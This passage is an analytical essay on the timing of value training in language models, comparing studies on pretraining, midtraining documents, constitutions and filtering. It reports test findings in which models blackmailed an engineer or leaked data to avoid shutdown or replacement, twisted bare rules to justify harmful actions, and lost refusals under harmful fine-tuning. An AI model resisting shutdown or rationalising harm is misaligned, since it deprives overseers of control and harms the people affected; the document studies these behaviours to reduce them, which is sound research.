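Defenders of early preferences often cite Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity, but its support for them is less direct than it seems. The large dataset that resists change is the whole pretraining corpus, and the material meant to instill a preference is only a small part of it. Tice and colleagues' documents came to 5.5 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning that followed used about 4 billion, so on size alone the two would resist change about equally. The rule also doesn't account for the order of training, because it treats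 the datasets as though the model had learned them together. Lu and colleagues found that order could matter greatly even when the amounts were identical. Ji and colleagues say they have not tested elasticity through the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

### Why the results on timing conflict

Sam and colleagues, whose best starting point depended on whether the tag steered the output, found much the same after a further round of training. They fine-tuned their finished assistants on school maths and then sent them harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, a start after 20 per cent of pretraining did best, and with the tag, a start at the first token still did. The timing results now look like this:

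| Study | Test | Timing that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Choices in AI scenarios after post-training | Throughout, with a short final stage close behind |
| Minder and colleagues | Moral dilemmas and a list of values | From the first token |
| Minder and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Midtraining, with or without an early start |
| Sam and colleagues | Harmful requests after maths training, ordinary sampling | After 20 per cent |
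| Sam and colleagues | The same requests, steered by the tag | From the start |
| Lu and colleagues | Refusals lost in later training | Last |

Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different things. Late training does well on tests of whether a model refuses, while early training does well on tests of how it ranks values or how reliably it connects a tag with harmful text. Minder and colleagues also deleted the part of the models' internal activity that drives refusal. The models then complied with harmful requests, but those with early reflections still did better on values. Refusal seems to be a simple response that recent examples can strengthen and later training can easily disturb, whereas a way of weighing values may need practice in many more contexts. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of small models and fits poorly with Tice and colleagues'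 finding that a short final stage did nearly as well on value-laden choices.

What counts as "early" also differs between the studies. Lu and colleagues' "first" position came after 49 billion tokens of ordinary training and only 500 million tokens before the end, so Minder and colleagues would call both of Lu and colleagues' positions late. Only some of the comparisons hold the amount of material constant. In Sam and colleagues' work, a later start meant less safety data, but they point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

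Scale probably explains part of the difference between Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's. The original late documents made up about 0.1 per cent of all the model's training text. OpenAI doesn't say how much text its model was trained on, but if it was more than about 2.7 trillion tokens, then the 340 million tokens of documents made up a smaller share than the one at which Lu and colleagues' effect had almost vanished. Modern models are often trained on far more. The comparison is loose, because one study measured refusals and the other a range of behaviour, but it gives a reason to repeat OpenAI's test with many times more documents.

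The experiments also differed in post-training. Tice and colleagues used fine-tuning and preference training, Minder and colleagues used only fine-tuning, and OpenAI used a great deal of reinforcement learning with no safety examples. None of these experiments tested the combination that matters most for a current product, which is a preference present from the first token of pretraining, followed by long reinforcement learning and proper safety training.

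### Replacing one preference with another

The direct test of flexibility would be to teach a model one preference in pretraining and then try to replace it. Roasts would do for an example. A developer could pretrain one model with reflections that disapprove of every insult and a matching model without them, then train both to write a harsh roast when a user asks for one. The cost of the early preference would be

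K = N(early preference) / N(neutral)

where N is the number of examples the model needs before it reliably follows the new rule. If K were close to 1, the early preference would have cost no flexibility. The developer should then train both models on something unrelated, such as chemistry, and check whether the old disapproval comes back.

None of the experiments described here has quite this design. Tice and colleagues came closest when they trained a model on stories of badly behaved AI systems. When the stories appeared throughout base-model training, the model chose the misaligned option 51 per cent of the time. Ordinary post-training reduced this to 27 per cent, lower than the 35 per cent for the model that had never read the stories. When the stories appeared only in midtraining or just after it, the rate was still about 45 per cent after the same post-training.

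So the unwanted preference that the model had trained on longest was the easiest to correct, which is the opposite of what the fresh start hypothesis would predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of bad examples may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to control. But correcting bad behaviour is a favourable case, because the rest of the model's training also pushes it towards good behaviour. Switching a model between two acceptable rules about insults might be harder or easier.

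The harmful fine-tuning in *Beyond Safe Data* is a hostile version of the same test. Without the provider's two aids, a model that had practised safety verdicts throughout pretraining came to comply with most harmful requests. If an attacker can replace an early preference that easily, a developer with better data and more computing power presumably can too. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that early preferences will protect open models, but it also suggests that those preferences would not greatly restrict what developers can change later.

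Retraining a moderately resistant preference would still take less compute than starting again to remove it. Pretraining Olmo 3's larger model took about 58 times as many GPU-hours as its supervised fine-tuning. Even if K were 10 and the developer had to enlarge the whole fine-tuning stage tenfold to change one rule, the extra work would be about a sixth of a new pretraining run. Starting again would take less compute only if K were more than about 50, and these experiments give no evidence of resistance on that scale.

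A developer could not easily estimate the burden of an old preference that seems to be gone but persists. The model that kept citing articles left out of its fine-tuning is a mild case. Lu and colleagues' copies passed the same tests after fine-tuning but behaved differently under further training. A company that replaced an early rule would therefore have to check for the old one after each later round of training, even unrelated rounds.

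## What developers do at each stage of training

A company that trains a preference into its base model may have to monitor that preference for as long as it builds on the model. Public information only partly shows whether companies take on this work. Most of what they disclose is in the system cards they release with their models. These documents describe a model's training and safety tests, but often cover the training data in a paragraph or two.

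### Score labels in a commercial model

Google is the only large developer known to have used conditional training in a flagship model. It attached control tokens for toxicity to part of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, released in 2023. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, cites PaLM 2 as a case of the method working in a larger model, and adds that the only preferences tried had been about toxicity and code style.

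Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that Google gave too few details about how it did this for others to follow the method. For their own open corpus, they trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's public collection of toxic comments and deleted each web sentence that scored above a threshold. On the page about the bridge, this would cut the insult and keep the other nineteen sentences. It discards less text than dropping whole documents, but the model still never trains on the insult.

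No developer appears to have disclosed using score labels in a later frontier model. The closest examples are research models, such as the one that Gao and colleagues trained with website names and the one that Cui and colleagues trained with quality grades. Google may have found that the labels added little once it did more post-training, or that they went out of date, or it may still use them without saying so. People at OpenAI know the method, since Korbak has worked there and OpenAI mentioned control sequences in its post on alignment midtraining as one way to make undesirable text useful in training. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI has used them in a product.

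### What developers remove before pretraining

The clearest case of a preference fixed in pretraining is the removal of text about weapons. OpenAI reports in the model card for gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI did not disclose how much text the filters removed or how accurate they were, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the filtering made.

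Other disclosures are vaguer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that follows the EU's AI Act, lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known material) as possible ways to keep out illegal content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification" of the training data, but that passage doesn't specify what the classifiers look for.

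OpenAI says it filtered weapons text from gpt-oss's training data to make the model safer. It doesn't explain why it dealt with weapons during pretraining when most preferences are left until later, but the flexibility argument suggests an answer. A rule against helping people build biological weapons is very unlikely to change, and few customers have a legitimate use for the instructions. OpenAI used the same filters for models from 2024 and 2025, even though it made the first large revision of its Model Spec in that period. By contrast, moderators need models that recognise hate speech, which was one of Meta's reasons for leaving Llama 2's training text largely unfiltered.

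A developer that releases open weights may also filter weapons text from the pretraining data because it doubts that refusals will hold, whatever it thinks about flexibility. Removing refusals is easier than teaching a model knowledge it never acquired.

The answer is less clear for biology that is closely related to the dangerous material. Vaccine researchers and weapon makers need some of the same knowledge, which may be why OpenAI reduced its biology datasets instead of deleting them. Anthropic handles much of this difficulty after training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block risky requests in biology and computer security, and Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted life scientists. Removing everything risky in biology from the training data would have made Mythos less useful to them.

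Anthropic also judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Removing material with classifiers did not remove this ability, so the company relies on safeguards and access rules to contain it. Filtering seems to be the tool for a small core of material that almost nobody should have, while later controls cover the much larger range of requests where the answer depends on who is asking.

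### Teaching a specification before the behaviour

Developers have recently begun to teach general values between pretraining and post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, describes one method. The developer writes a specification, then has a language model turn it into varied documents that discuss the specification's requirements and the reasons for them. The base model trains on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction, and then on conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

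The documents are meant to settle an ambiguity in the conversations. Suppose the conversations show an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might value things that ordinary people can afford, favour American things, or just have opinions about cheese. The conversations fit all three explanations, so the model can't learn from them which one to apply to art or transport.

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this with two specifications, one that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and one that explained them by a liking for America. They trained a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on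 economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well.

In a more serious test, a model in charge of a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The specification for this test explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations with the reasoning written out, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent.

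The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed. Models trained on 41 million tokens of them did as well as models trained without them on 40 to 60 times as many example conversations. When the examples included written reasoning, the reduction on Qwen3-32B was only about tenfold, and with the largest sets of such examples, fine-tuning alone did nearly as well. Someone who thinks post-training is enough can fairly cite that last result, but the test may have become too easy to show a difference, since both methods were close to zero by then.

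The specification's content also mattered. Some models given only bare rules twisted them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases. Breaking the rules into more detailed ones reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind them reduced it to 2 per cent. This fits Anthropic's decision to replace its list of principles with a long explanation.

For the email tests, the researchers added the documents to models that had already been through post-training, to find out whether the method could help finished products. This is useful to a developer who wants to revise a rule late. However, a capable model with an established identity might take the documents as a description of how its developer wants it to act, and merely imitate it. Teaching the specification before the model learns to be an assistant should reduce that risk, but this gives no particular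 reason to start from the first token rather than later in pretraining.

### Claude and its constitution

Anthropic has gone further and used this kind of training in its products. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to fictional tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools to act by itself. The researchers concluded that where this training gave too little guidance, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

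To change those expectations, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Training on a large set of both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers also rewrote documents as questions and answers, but the original form taught the constitution's contents better. They suggest this is because a model already learns facts from documents, whereas invented facts in a chat may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

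Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to versions of a smaller Claude model, and those trained on the documents stayed ahead of the one that wasn't. OpenAI's experiment had found little lasting effect from its documents, but differences in set-up could explain this. Anthropic's documents described the character the assistant was supposed to have, and its reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI used stories about other AI systems and left out safety training.

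The same work contains strong evidence for post-training. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three tests. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced this only to 15 per cent. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice reduced it to about 1 per cent. This is ordinary chat fine-tuning, and it needed far less text than the documents did. The figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that the conversations work better than the documents, and Kutasov and colleagues recommend using both.

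Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. It has not published how many tokens of documents it used to train those models. In the experiments, the documents came after pretraining and before the chat examples. Anthropic was less specific in its announcement of the new constitution, saying that it uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude writes some of its own training material. The experiments also don't isolate how much the documents contributed to the production models, because Anthropic improved its other safety training at the same time.

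### Why developers insert preferences late

OpenAI tested its documents in midtraining because changes there are "easier to derisk" than changes to pretraining, so developers are more likely to adopt them. It does not elaborate, but a mistake in midtraining spoils only a short run. Developers can return to the model saved just before that run and try again, or train several versions from it and compare them. They may not discover a mistake in the first trillion tokens of pretraining until the whole run is over.

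This concern is related to flexibility but not quite the same. A developer could be certain that its rules will never change and still not want to risk an expensive pretraining run on an unproven method. The remark also gives little support to the view that post-training is enough, since anyone sure of that would have no need to derisk an earlier intervention.

Developers can answer most of the flexibility argument by adding the documents late in training, which takes far less compute than pretraining. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 9 million GPU-hours to pretrain, but only about 25 to train on 41 million tokens of documents. A model that large may well need more documents. If they have to make up 0.1 per cent of all the model's training data, as Lu and colleagues' results on refusals suggest, the figure rises to about 9,000 GPU-hours, which is still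 a thousandth of pretraining. Developers would also have to repeat post-training and the safety tests. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late captured most of the benefit, and they stress that developers can do this with a model they have already pretrained.

The developer also has to write new documents whenever the specification changes. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes turning such documents into training data by hand as "slow, brittle, and expensive" and proposes generating the data directly from the specification. Post-training examples go out of date in the same way, so the effort of writing documents is not a reason to wait until post-training.

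The remaining premise is that different users need different rules. A developer can meet this need by keeping a copy of the model from before it was trained on the documents and training separate versions from that copy. The cheese experiment showed this on a small scale by producing assistants with two different sets of values from one base model and one set of conversations. Developers can also use documents to explain a rule and its exceptions, such as a default that a business may switch off, which they can't do with a label of "good" or "bad". Customers without access to the earlier model still depend on the exceptions the developer included.

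### Base models that have already practised being assistants

Developers have been cautious about putting values into pretraining but much less cautious about putting in tasks. Singh (2026), the head of pretraining at Arcee AI, describes the change in a talk, *The Base Model is Dead*. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes three categories of pretraining data labeled "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning. They contain questions with answers and conversations of a kind once used only in post-training. Arcee used synthetic text on a very large scale for Trinity Large, mostly existing documents rephrased by models, and Moonshot AI did something similar for Kimi K2.

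Developers include questions, reasoning and tool use in the base model's training data to improve its capabilities, because reinforcement learning seems to work best when the model already has the component skills it needs. Including this material early should also make the shift to post-training less abrupt, which matters for the many large models that are mixtures of experts. These models send each token to a few of many sub-networks. If post-training text looks very different from anything in pretraining, they may send too much of it to the same few experts, and developers then have to force the load back into balance.

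Microsoft AI (2026) took a different route, training MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch on what it calls "clean, enterprise-grade data", without using the outputs of other companies' models. According to Singh, the company excluded all synthetic text and filtered machine-written pages out of the web data. The mixture is still far from a plain sample of the internet, since Singh puts web text at 15 per cent of it, compared with about 85 per cent for GPT-3, though the two recipes may not define web text in the same way.

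These practices weaken the idea of a neutral base model, even where nobody intended to teach a value, because example answers have a tone and a length and sometimes include a refusal. A model asked to rephrase the page about the bridge might soften the insult, particularly if it had been trained to be polite. OpenAI generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, and lists instruction following and safety among the data's possible uses. Habits learned under one version of the Model Spec could reach the next generation this way. The disclosure doesn't separate pretraining from later stages, so it's unclear whether any of this text entered the base model.

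Soldaini and colleagues go further and call the criteria behind ordinary quality filters "inherently ideological". That is a strong description of a rule that drops paragraphs without a full stop. A preference-neutral base model now mostly means one whose developer has tried not to settle disputed questions of value in advance, even though the model may have seen examples of an assistant at work.

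### Which position the practice fits

| Practice | Flexibility | Post-training is enough | Preferences from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weapons text | Fits, as the rule is stable | Fits poorly | Fits on timing, though not on method |
| No disclosed score labels since PaLM 2 | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Documents about a specification after pretraining | Fits | Fits only if finished models improve | Fits in part |
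| Instruction-style data in pretraining | Fits, as most users want the skills | Says little either way | Says little either way |

The flexibility argument fits this record best. Developers fix a few things early that hardly anyone will want to change, and train in their detailed, often revised values at later stages that they can redo. But the record doesn't show that flexibility is their motive. The only explicit reason in it is OpenAI's, which concerns risk.

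Several of these practices are consistent with more than one position. The absence of score labels fits both reasons for waiting, but developers could also be using labels without disclosing it. Anthropic's use of documents fits the view that preferences should stay easy to revise, and someone who favors post-training could also accept it because it improved finished models. It also supports part of the case for setting preferences early, because Anthropic found that a model's expectations from pretraining still affect its behavior where later training is limited. However, Anthropic corrected those expectations by training the model on more documents after it had already been pretrained on web text.
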